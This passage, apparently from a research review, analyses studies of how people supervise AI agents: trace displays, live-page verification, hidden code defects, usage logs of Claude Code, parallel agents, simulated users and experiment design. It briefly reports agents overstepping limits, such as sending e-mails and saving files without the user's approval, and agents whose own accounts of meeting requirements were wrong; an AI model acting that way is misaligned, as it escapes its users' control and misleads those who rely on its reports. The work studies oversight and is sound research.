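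Accuracy rose from 73% with the original trace to 77% with the new design, but only because people rejected no correct answers, down from two. The new design didn't help them catch more wrong answers.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

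| Effect of the new design | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People caught errors about 41 seconds faster with the new design, but the interval for that difference includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that the design saves time. The interval for the difference in confidence only just excludes zero. It is based on 11 judgements with each interface, and the calculation treats them as independent although they all came from the same 12 people.

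If the rise in confidence is real, it removes a useful warning of mistakes. With the original trace, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64 on average) than when they accepted a correct one (5.05), so double-checking whenever they felt unsure would have caught some of their mistakes. With the new design, average confidence was almost the same in both cases, and slightly higher for wrong answers.

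The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent was wrong to say it had been met. An independent judge could avoid some of these false ticks, though it would make errors of its own. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. One pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough.

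The browser may also have made the two interfaces perform more alike, because many participants used it to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the field, where most experiments use artificial checking tasks. Outside a study, people may well catch fewer than 13 of 24 errors.

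### Live pages instead of a log

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found a similar pattern with a different design. They first examined 96 web-agent runs and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average run were needed to verify the answer. Their system, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages needed to check the answer, opens them as live web pages with the agent's search terms and filters in place, and highlights the relevant parts.

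One agent searched for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A HANSEL user can see the wrong location on the page, correct it there and get the right results without starting again.

Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary answer with source links for another four. Both included a step-by-step log. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to notice the errors and submit the right answers.

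| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right submission when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Right submission when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Average time for right submissions | 168 s | 130 s |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The gains in speed and confidence were statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not. When the agent was wrong, the difference was only two submissions out of 28. Across this study and the one by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people dealt correctly with 30 of 52 wrong answers using the older displays and 32 of 52 using the new ones. Participants' tasks differed slightly between the two experiments, but neither experiment gives much reason to think the new displays help people catch many more errors.

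Zhang and colleagues also saw some participants check that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accept the answer without checking that those actions were done correctly. People may still not investigate an answer when live pages make it easier to do so.

### Finding a fact is easier than noticing an error

Two experiments with visual displays did find higher accuracy. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to look up facts about long agent runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. They answered 93% of the questions correctly in an average of 90 seconds with AgentGUI, which separates different kinds of activity visually, compared with 80% in 145 seconds with the agent's standard dashboard. One very low score accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

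*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a graph and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. With the graph, they answered 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 76% with an ordinary terminal log, and took less than half as long.

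These results are compatible with the flat error-catching rates. Readers who are asked where an error is know that there is one, and multiple-choice options narrow the search further. Someone checking an aquarium price doesn't know whether anything is wrong, let alone which of a dozen steps to suspect. The red marks in VibeTrace also appear only when the software registers a failure, such as a command returning an error. A guessed ticket price would cause no such failure, so the step would look normal.

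### Checks that can't reveal the mistake

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do when nothing signals an error. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

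In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its work might not reveal it.

The researchers could follow 71 cases with a hidden defect:

| How far participants got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the built-in checks | 65 |
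| Tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects in other ways, for a total of 28. Most of the failures happened even though people had checked the work. In 23 cases they did only generic checks, and in five they had the evidence in front of them but didn't understand it.

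In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. An interface may therefore get more useful information by asking users what they have checked than by asking how confident they are.

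The share of defects fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents had no clear effect.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces should show which requirements nobody has tested and help users construct a test. A requirements list that did this would be more useful than one that relies on the agent's own account. For example, "refunds reduce the balance" could stay unticked until someone had run a case in which the code might fail. The researchers haven't tested this idea.

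A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after one in which the built-in checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and success varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

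## How newcomers and experienced users hand over control

Most experiments on agent interfaces give people an hour or two with a system they have never used. Someone who has worked with the same agent every day for months may supervise it differently. A small laboratory study shows how newcomers react when an agent acts for them, and usage logs from Claude Code show how supervision differs between people who have had a few sessions and people who have had hundreds.

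### Students who wanted a last look

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can search files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent with such a wide range of actions. The tasks used invented documents, and the e-mails went to a test account.

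The researchers chose tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. They considered the privacy risk moderate for the e-mail and the assignment and low for the rest. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5:

| Task | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wanted to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
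| Write and send an e-mail to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Pick the final version of an assignment | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Participants trusted the agent less with the e-mail, but their trust recovered on the next task. Their desire to be asked before the agent acted changed even more, and was significantly stronger for the e-mail than for any other task.

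The students could not choose how much control to keep, because this version of OpenClaw sent e-mails and saved files without showing them to the students first. The last column therefore records their preferences, which can differ a lot from what they would have done if OpenClaw had asked for approval. In Yan's experiment, for example, people who had told the assistant to ask first then approved most of the overreach it asked about.

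Pochampally and colleagues conclude that students withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, but not because of high stakes alone. Their main evidence is the difference in trust between the e-mail task and the assignment task. But in the assignment task, OpenClaw only named the file to submit, and the student could check it before submitting, so the agent did nothing irreversible. The e-mail task also got the lowest rating for success, which may explain some of the lost trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice could have affected the ratings too.

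The researchers use *delegation regret* to describe what users feel when an agent competently does something they would not have authorised. One student had told OpenClaw to send the e-mail once it was written, but still felt that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". The student might have wanted to add or remove something first. All 20 students wrote that the agent had sent the e-mail without checking with them, and 18 wanted a preview.

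The e-mail is an awkward example of an unauthorised action, because the task was to send it, although the students did not get the chance to read it first. The schedule task fits the definition better, because OpenClaw saved a file to the student's folder without notice. This surprised eight students, even though the schedule was useful.

The researchers inferred regret from written answers, not from a rating. Some of those answers were to a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invites complaints. The results therefore don't show how strong the regret was or whether it would fade with practice.

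### What changes over hundreds of sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when permission prompts were still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks something or the user stops it.

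Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, the 97% approval rate for permission prompts is a poor measure of how carefully experienced users supervise, because much of their supervision happens outside those prompts.

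The longest turns also grew. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause and that the models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

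A long turn isn't always a sign of trust, though. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis by a company that sells software for measuring developers' productivity, describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. Another resumed every ten minutes to check for something and produced no output.

The programmers' habits are consistent with the students' wish for approval. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and estimates that 0.8% were irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an e-mail to a customer, which is close to the action the students most wanted to approve. Someone could sensibly let an agent edit hundreds of files without asking and still insist on reading every e-mail before it is sent.

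### How often the agent asks

The agent can also stop on its own. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action.

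*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data from almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent more often (4.5% of turns) than it asked for clarification (about 3%). Turn lengths were roughly similar to those in Anthropic's data, with a median of 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes.

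The two sources cover different users and periods, and may count questions differently. Anthropic had Claude classify why it stopped, and the categories include stops to gather test results, which a stricter count of clarifying questions might leave out. Whether Claude Code asks more often than users interrupt will remain unclear until someone applies one definition to both sets of logs.

### Defaults, dropouts and harder tasks

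Anthropic's reading is plausible, but at least three other explanations could produce the same trends.

The default setting may explain part of the difference between new and experienced users. New users got permission prompts whether or not they wanted them, and some may have taken a while to turn them off, as Anthropic acknowledges. The setting could also affect interruptions. A user who sees a prompt can refuse the action there, but a user who has turned prompts off can only interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if people were no more watchful than before.

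A rough calculation suggests that experienced users' greater tendency to turn prompts off doesn't fully explain why they interrupt more. If that were the only difference, with the share who turn prompts off rising from 20% to 40%, and sessions with and without prompts had equally many turns, then for interruptions to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns without prompts and only 1% of turns with them. That gap seems unlikely. The switch to auto mode in August 2026 offers a better test, since newcomers no longer start with routine prompts. If they now interrupt about as often as experienced users did before, the old default was probably the main cause of the difference.

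Another possibility is that the mix of users changed while individuals behaved as before. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the report five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to work without prompts from the start. For example, if 20 of 100 newcomers always turn prompts off and the other 80 never do, the share working without prompts is 20%. If 10 of the first group and 15 of the second are still using the tool months later, that share doubles to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour.

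Some evidence suggests that less skilled users give up more easily. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When sessions ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, novices abandoned 19% of them without having produced any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. People who often fail are presumably also more likely to stop using the product, though abandoning a session doesn't itself show that.

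Experienced users may also take on harder work, which could explain both trends. Claude Code users interrupt more often on complex tasks. Among the agents that customers built, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve every step of a long task. Someone who moved from small fixes to large projects might therefore approve less and interrupt more without having changed their approach to supervision.

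Harder work can also mean more actions per turn, and so more chances to interrupt. In Anthropic's later analysis, a typical novice prompt set off about five actions, and a typical expert prompt about 12. If users had the same small chance of interrupting at every action, going from five actions to 12 would raise the interruption rate from 5% to almost 12% of turns, a larger rise than Anthropic observed. The comparison is inexact because the analysis defines expertise as knowledge of the task, not time spent with Claude Code. Still, a higher interruption rate per turn doesn't have to mean that users are paying closer attention.

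These explanations and Anthropic's own could all be partly true. To separate them, researchers would need to follow the same users over time and compare turns with similar tasks, lengths and approval settings.

### Were the interruptions the right ones?

Even if experienced users watch more closely, the interruption rate doesn't show how well they supervise. If an agent goes wrong in 100 of 1,000 turns and the user interrupts 90 turns, the interruption rate is 9%, but the user might have caught 80 mistakes and stopped 10 good turns, or caught 20 mistakes and stopped 70 good turns. To tell these cases apart, someone has to judge the turns that users left alone as well as those they stopped.

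In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users had enough help to carry on alone. Claude assigned these reasons from the transcripts, so they leave out any mistake that both the user and Claude missed.

Interventions can also fall as an agent's work improves. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models and the product improved during those months, so staff may have had less to correct.

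Interrupting seems to be a small part of supervision in the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected. Users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, for instance by correcting it or reporting that something was broken. They objected about ten times as often as they interrupted. Most visible correction therefore happens after the agent has stopped, so users can make it without having watched the agent work.

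Some interruptions don't require the user to be watching the agent either. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although this makes up only 0.1% of its actions. These users were responding to a request for approval, the kind of supervision that experienced users have supposedly moved away from.

Frequent objections from users don't guarantee safe code. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code they kept as when it wrote none of it. But an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the agent may not account for the whole gap.

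Usage logs also miss supervision outside the session. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft. They set limits before giving the agent a task, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which saves time but works only if the tests cover the mistake. A developer who writes good instructions and strict tests may supervise well while rarely interrupting the agent.

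Anthropic argues from its findings that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action. The data show that many people stop doing so when they can, but not whether watching and interrupting protects people any better, because they don't include a count of the harmful actions missed under each approach.

### Several agents at once

Watching several agents is harder than watching one. OpenAI reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of users of its coding agent Codex among its own staff regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which requires running several agents in parallel. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's paper on this shift has no data on whether the work got better or took less time overall.

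For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft Research who regularly run several coding agents. Three at a time was the most common number. They ran several mainly to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting, much as some Magentic-UI users wanted to run tasks in the background. But the developers forgot what they had asked each agent to do, and sometimes found that one had been waiting for an answer. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed the quickest response.

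The researchers built ParallelPilot to help with this. Before the agents start, it identifies which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, and suggests which tasks to run in parallel. A dashboard then shows what each agent is doing. If an agent has a question, its card turns yellow and blinks, and the developer can read the question there and open the right window to answer it. ParallelPilot also keeps summaries of each session for developers who have lost track.

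Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, each worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one without. They spent up to 20 minutes on each project, which had six tasks.

| | Without | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
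| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed input (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent successfully (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed tasks 63% faster and found the agents much easier to track. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement.

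The gain in speed doesn't account for reviewing or merging the code, which the developers didn't have to do. Long and colleagues checked only that the reported changes were present. At the measured rates, a task took about 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and 2.2 with it. If reviewing each task took another five minutes in both cases, the gain would shrink from 63% to about 20%.

ParallelPilot may also make people less inclined to review. One developer said that with the plan in view they tended to keep going and were "less likely to ask follow-up questions in the terminal and deeply inspect". Others had found that checking each window by hand was tedious but helped them remember what the agents were doing. The dashboard shows clearly which agents have stopped, but it gives an agent building the wrong feature the same blue "running" label as one building the right one.

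## How far these experiments can compare designs

Every method for studying agent interfaces leaves some questions unanswered. For example, ParallelPilot helped developers finish small projects faster in sessions of up to 20 minutes, but the experiment couldn't show whether it would help over a working week.

| Method | What researchers can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | How an agent's results change when it gets a certain kind of help | Whether people would give that help, and what it would cost them |
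| Wizard-of-Oz study | How people respond to an interface when the agent's behaviour is fixed | Whether software can do what the researchers did by hand |
| Randomised laboratory experiment | Whether the design caused a difference | Whether the difference would last in people's own work |
| Usage logs | What people do over months of real work | Why they do it, and which mistakes nobody noticed |

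A disappointing Wizard-of-Oz result is often easier to generalise than a good one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared their displays by hand, and people still caught no more errors, so software that produced the same displays would be unlikely to do better. If people had caught more errors, someone would still have had to show that software could select the evidence as well as the researchers did.

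Companies could learn more from usage logs by randomly assigning new users to different default settings. Differences between the groups would then come from the defaults rather than from the kinds of users who choose each setting.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes researchers as having to choose between expensive human studies and benchmarks with no human in them. Simulated users could offer an alternative, provided they behave enough like real ones.

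### Do simulated users behave like people?

Two of the most direct tests use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people played the customer instead, across all 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tended to make its job easier. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its customer messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and rarely wrote short ones. The paper also scores how closely simulators match people, using an index that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

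In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shop tasks, ranging from ones the agent had always failed with a simulated customer to ones it had always completed, so its simulated success rate averaged 50%. Its overall rate with participants in the United States was close, at 45.2%, but within difficulty levels the two rates differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. The agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time. Chance probably explains part of this, because the researchers sorted the tasks by just five simulated runs. If the agent had failed a task five times through bad luck, it would do better next time with any customer.

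In the same study, one agent's score on the full set of shop tasks also varied from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which model played the customer. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated customers were a less accurate match for the second group.

Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 from simulations. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with real people to the user, compared with 40.0% in simulation. Simulation may therefore hide users' misunderstandings, which a better interface could prevent.

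A simulated user can also seem real without judging work as a real user would. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators tried to tell simulated users of coding agents from real ones, and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance. But *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested the same kind of simulator with new agents and found that it responded passively at least once in 96.1% of sessions, by accepting the work or telling the agent to continue.

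This happens because the simulator chooses among messages the real user sent in recorded sessions, and these may not fit what a new agent does. For example, a complaint about saving a change too early makes no sense if the new agent hasn't saved anything. Kim and colleagues instead extract what the user wanted and what made them object, then generate new replies from that. Their simulator's replies were more similar to real ones than those of any other simulator they tested, but scored only 53.2 out of 100 for similarity, and 44.9 when it had to write three in a row.

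*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether simulated users would at least rank agents correctly. The researchers tested six simulators on 351 real sessions and compared the resulting rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The best simulator reached a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.67. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so it put 30 pairs in the same order as the real users and six in the opposite order. The simulator that best matched users' overall behaviour reversed ten pairs.

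In one of their examples, a simulated user failed at the kind of judgement that oversight requires. It asked two agents for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files and the other delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". Existing checks on simulators can miss this fault. When Zhou and colleagues told simulated users to approve broken work, those users got higher combined scores from three earlier evaluation methods than normal simulated users did.

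Better instructions don't easily solve the problem. In a small test for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, a prompt based on how the simulator differed from real people made some of its behaviour more realistic but lowered its overall index from 70.9 to 64.6. The paper recommends using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the conclusions. This human check is essential for research on permission prompts, because none of these studies measured whether a simulated user's attention declines over a long session as a person's does.

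### How many judgements a comparison needs

Studies with real people are often too small to compare similar designs. In the trace study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. Suppose the true rates are exactly these, *p*₁ = 0.729 and *p*₂ = 0.771. The number of independent judgements needed for each design is approximately

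*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). With the figures filled in, this is

7.84 × 0.3741 / 0.001736 ≈ 1,690.

The experiment would need about 1,700 judgements per design, roughly 35 times as many as it had.

Judgements by the same person aren't independent, since a careful person tends to be careful every time. If each person uses only one design and makes *m* judgements, *n* grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how alike one person's judgements are. With four judgements each and a *ρ* of 0.1, each design needs about 2,200 judgements, from 550 people. Having everyone use both designs, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did, cancels out some of the differences between people and reduces the number of judgements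 needed.

Few designers would pay for 1,100 participants to confirm a four-point gain, so it makes more sense to plan for the smallest improvement that would matter. Detecting a rise from 54% to 64% in the share of wrong answers caught would take about 375 wrong answers per design. For a rise from 50% to 90%, the formula gives only 17, although it somewhat underestimates the number needed when samples are this small.

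Small studies can still reveal large failures. Ten of 12 attempts at the aquarium task went wrong, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 98% for the failure rate. That estimate is imprecise, but it shows that the person and agent together were unreliable on that task. A problem that affects one user in five has a 93% chance of affecting at least one of 12 participants.

Small studies also produce designs worth testing, even if measuring the effect of such a design would take hundreds of people. The twelve participants in the trace study's second stage wanted to know when the agent had failed to find something, so the researchers used different symbols for missing and contradictory information in their final display.

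### Choosing what to measure

Larger samples don't help if a study measures the wrong thing. Trust, confidence, reliance and error detection are different things, so one can rise while another falls. Confidence here means how sure a person is of their own verdict, not of the agent.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates reliance from error detection. It treats a decision as the result of how convincing an answer looks and how convincing it has to look before the person accepts it. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is

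*d*′ = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted),

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d*′ of zero means that the person can't tell them apart.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying questions raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 76% and of flawed answers from 39% to 52%. People's ability to tell the two apart, measured by *d*′, rose only from 0.56 to 0.66. If acceptance had risen only for correct answers, *d*′ would have reached 0.99. The questions mostly made people more willing to accept answers, whether correct or flawed, which could easily show up as an improvement on a trust questionnaire.

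Users' feelings can also improve without a clear gain in accuracy, as confidence did with the trace study's new display and trust did with TaskVM. These feelings affect whether people enjoy a product and keep using it, but they don't measure control.

A study of control should report, as its main result, how much harm remains when the task is over. Counting the errors people notice isn't enough, since some participants noticed the guessed aquarium price and still didn't reach the right answer. Researchers should also report how often people blocked or spoiled correct work and how much time they spent supervising. If they measure trust or confidence, they should report it separately for cases where the agent was right and cases where it was wrong.

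These experiments also need a sound definition of an error. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic scoring had marked as failures. They rated a third of the conversations it had passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. An automatic check works well for a wrong payment but less well for an unsuitable hotel, because suitability depends partly on the guest. Simulated users' ratings can't replace people's either, because GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were higher than people's by 18% of the scale.

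### How results age

The agents in these experiments ran on models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.6 Sol, and measured error rates become outdated whenever a better model comes out. The remaining errors are also harder to notice, because obvious mistakes tend to disappear first and people look less carefully for something they rarely find. On longer tasks, an error may occur among hundreds of correct actions, when the user may have been doing other work for an hour.

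Suppose a user reviews 1,000 actions at ten seconds each, which takes almost three hours. An older agent makes 100 errors, and the user catches half. A newer agent makes ten errors, and the user, who now expects few, catches two.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 50 | 2 |
| Errors left | 50 | 8 |
| Review time per error caught | 3 min 20 s | 83 min |

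The user catches a smaller share of the new agent's errors, but far fewer remain because the agent makes fewer. Reviewing every action may no longer be worthwhile if a typical error takes ten minutes to fix, but it still is if an error could delete a company's database. Applying the old catch rate to the new agent would overstate the benefit of review, and applying the old error rate would overstate the need for it.

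Some findings depend mainly on the agent and others on human attention, so they will age differently.

| Finding | Depends mainly on | Likely change as agents improve |
|---|---|---|
| Help from a user raises scores on questions with known answers | Agent quality | The gain shrinks |
| Users take over because the agent is slow or wrong | Agent quality | Fewer takeovers |
| An automated reviewer misses some dangerous actions | Quality of the reviewing model | Needs measuring again with each version |
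| People approve prompts out of habit | Human attention | Persists, and may get worse as errors become rarer |
| A reasonable-looking process makes a wrong answer convincing | Human attention | Persists, and may get worse as explanations improve |
| People lose track of several agents at once | Human attention | Persists if they use the extra capacity to run more agents |
| People catch about half of wrong answers | Both | Hard to predict, because the remaining errors differ |

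The findings about attention should last longer, though a new interface or a serious mistake could change people's habits. The finding that users often discover what they want only during the work doesn't depend on either.

### An experiment on plan review and action approval

No experiment has yet measured how plan review and action approval work together on tasks lasting hours. Researchers could run one in Magentic-UI, where Mozannar and colleagues made it possible to switch the two controls on and off separately. They would randomly assign people to four groups: plan review only, action approval only, both, or neither. Everyone could still pause the agent and take over the browser.

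MagenticLite, the successor that Behl and colleagues presented, also has approval settings, but researchers would have to add a plan editor. However, they could run its models on their own computers and keep the same versions throughout the study. According to @IT's *「賢さよりツール連携力が重要」 Microsoftが実験的な小型AIエージェント基盤を公開* (2026), MagenticLite's browser model can also retain important information over hundreds of steps, which long tasks would require.

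Each participant would supervise an agent on two tasks of about two hours each, on different days. One task might be to organise a meeting for 30 people by comparing hotels, booking rooms, writing to guests and updating a calendar. The websites would be imitations, so mistakes would do no real damage. While the agent worked, participants would do a paid job of their own, such as proofreading, and they would lose part of a bonus for errors left at the end.

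The researchers would plant three errors in each task, or about one per 100 actions if the agent takes 300:

| Where the error first appears | Example | Earliest chance to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| In the plan | The plan gives the wrong week | Plan review |
| In an action | The agent picks a non-refundable room against instructions | Action approval |
| In the result | The guest list leaves someone out | A check at the end |

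An error in the plan would have to lead to the same wrong booking in the groups that didn't review plans, unless somebody corrected it. Errors in the result, which neither control is aimed at, would test whether people who have already approved a plan or a series of actions check the finished work less carefully. The researchers would also log the agent's own unplanned errors and analyse them separately.

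The main outcome would be the total cost to the user in minutes:

*C* = *T* + Σ*rᵢ*.

Here *T* is the working time the person loses to supervision, and *rᵢ* is the time it would take to repair the *i*th problem left at the end, including any the user caused by changing correct work. Researchers could estimate *T* by comparing how much proofreading people finish with and without an agent to supervise. This would include the time people need to get back to work after an interruption, which is missed if researchers only time the answers to prompts. If action approval took 15 minutes per task but saved an average of 30 minutes of repairs, it would be worth having. Some harms, such as a leaked document, can't sensibly be converted into minutes and would need to be counted separately.

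Suppose turning on one of the controls reduces the share of planted errors left uncorrected from 60% to 50%. To detect that reduction, the formula gives 385 errors with the control and 385 without it. With six errors per person and a *ρ* of 0.1, the experiment would need about 196 people, 49 in each group, and almost 800 hours of their time. It would need about four times as many people to find out whether plan review changes the benefit of action approval by ten percentage points. A first study could estimate that change with a wide confidence interval.

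Simulated users could do the same tasks beforehand to expose faulty instructions and broken websites. If the researchers published the simulated results before recruiting anyone, the experiment would also test whether simulated users can predict which controls help real people.

Repeating the experiment with rarer errors would show how the value of each control changes as agents improve, but would require a larger study. With only one planted error per person, the basic comparison would need about 770 people and over 3,000 hours.
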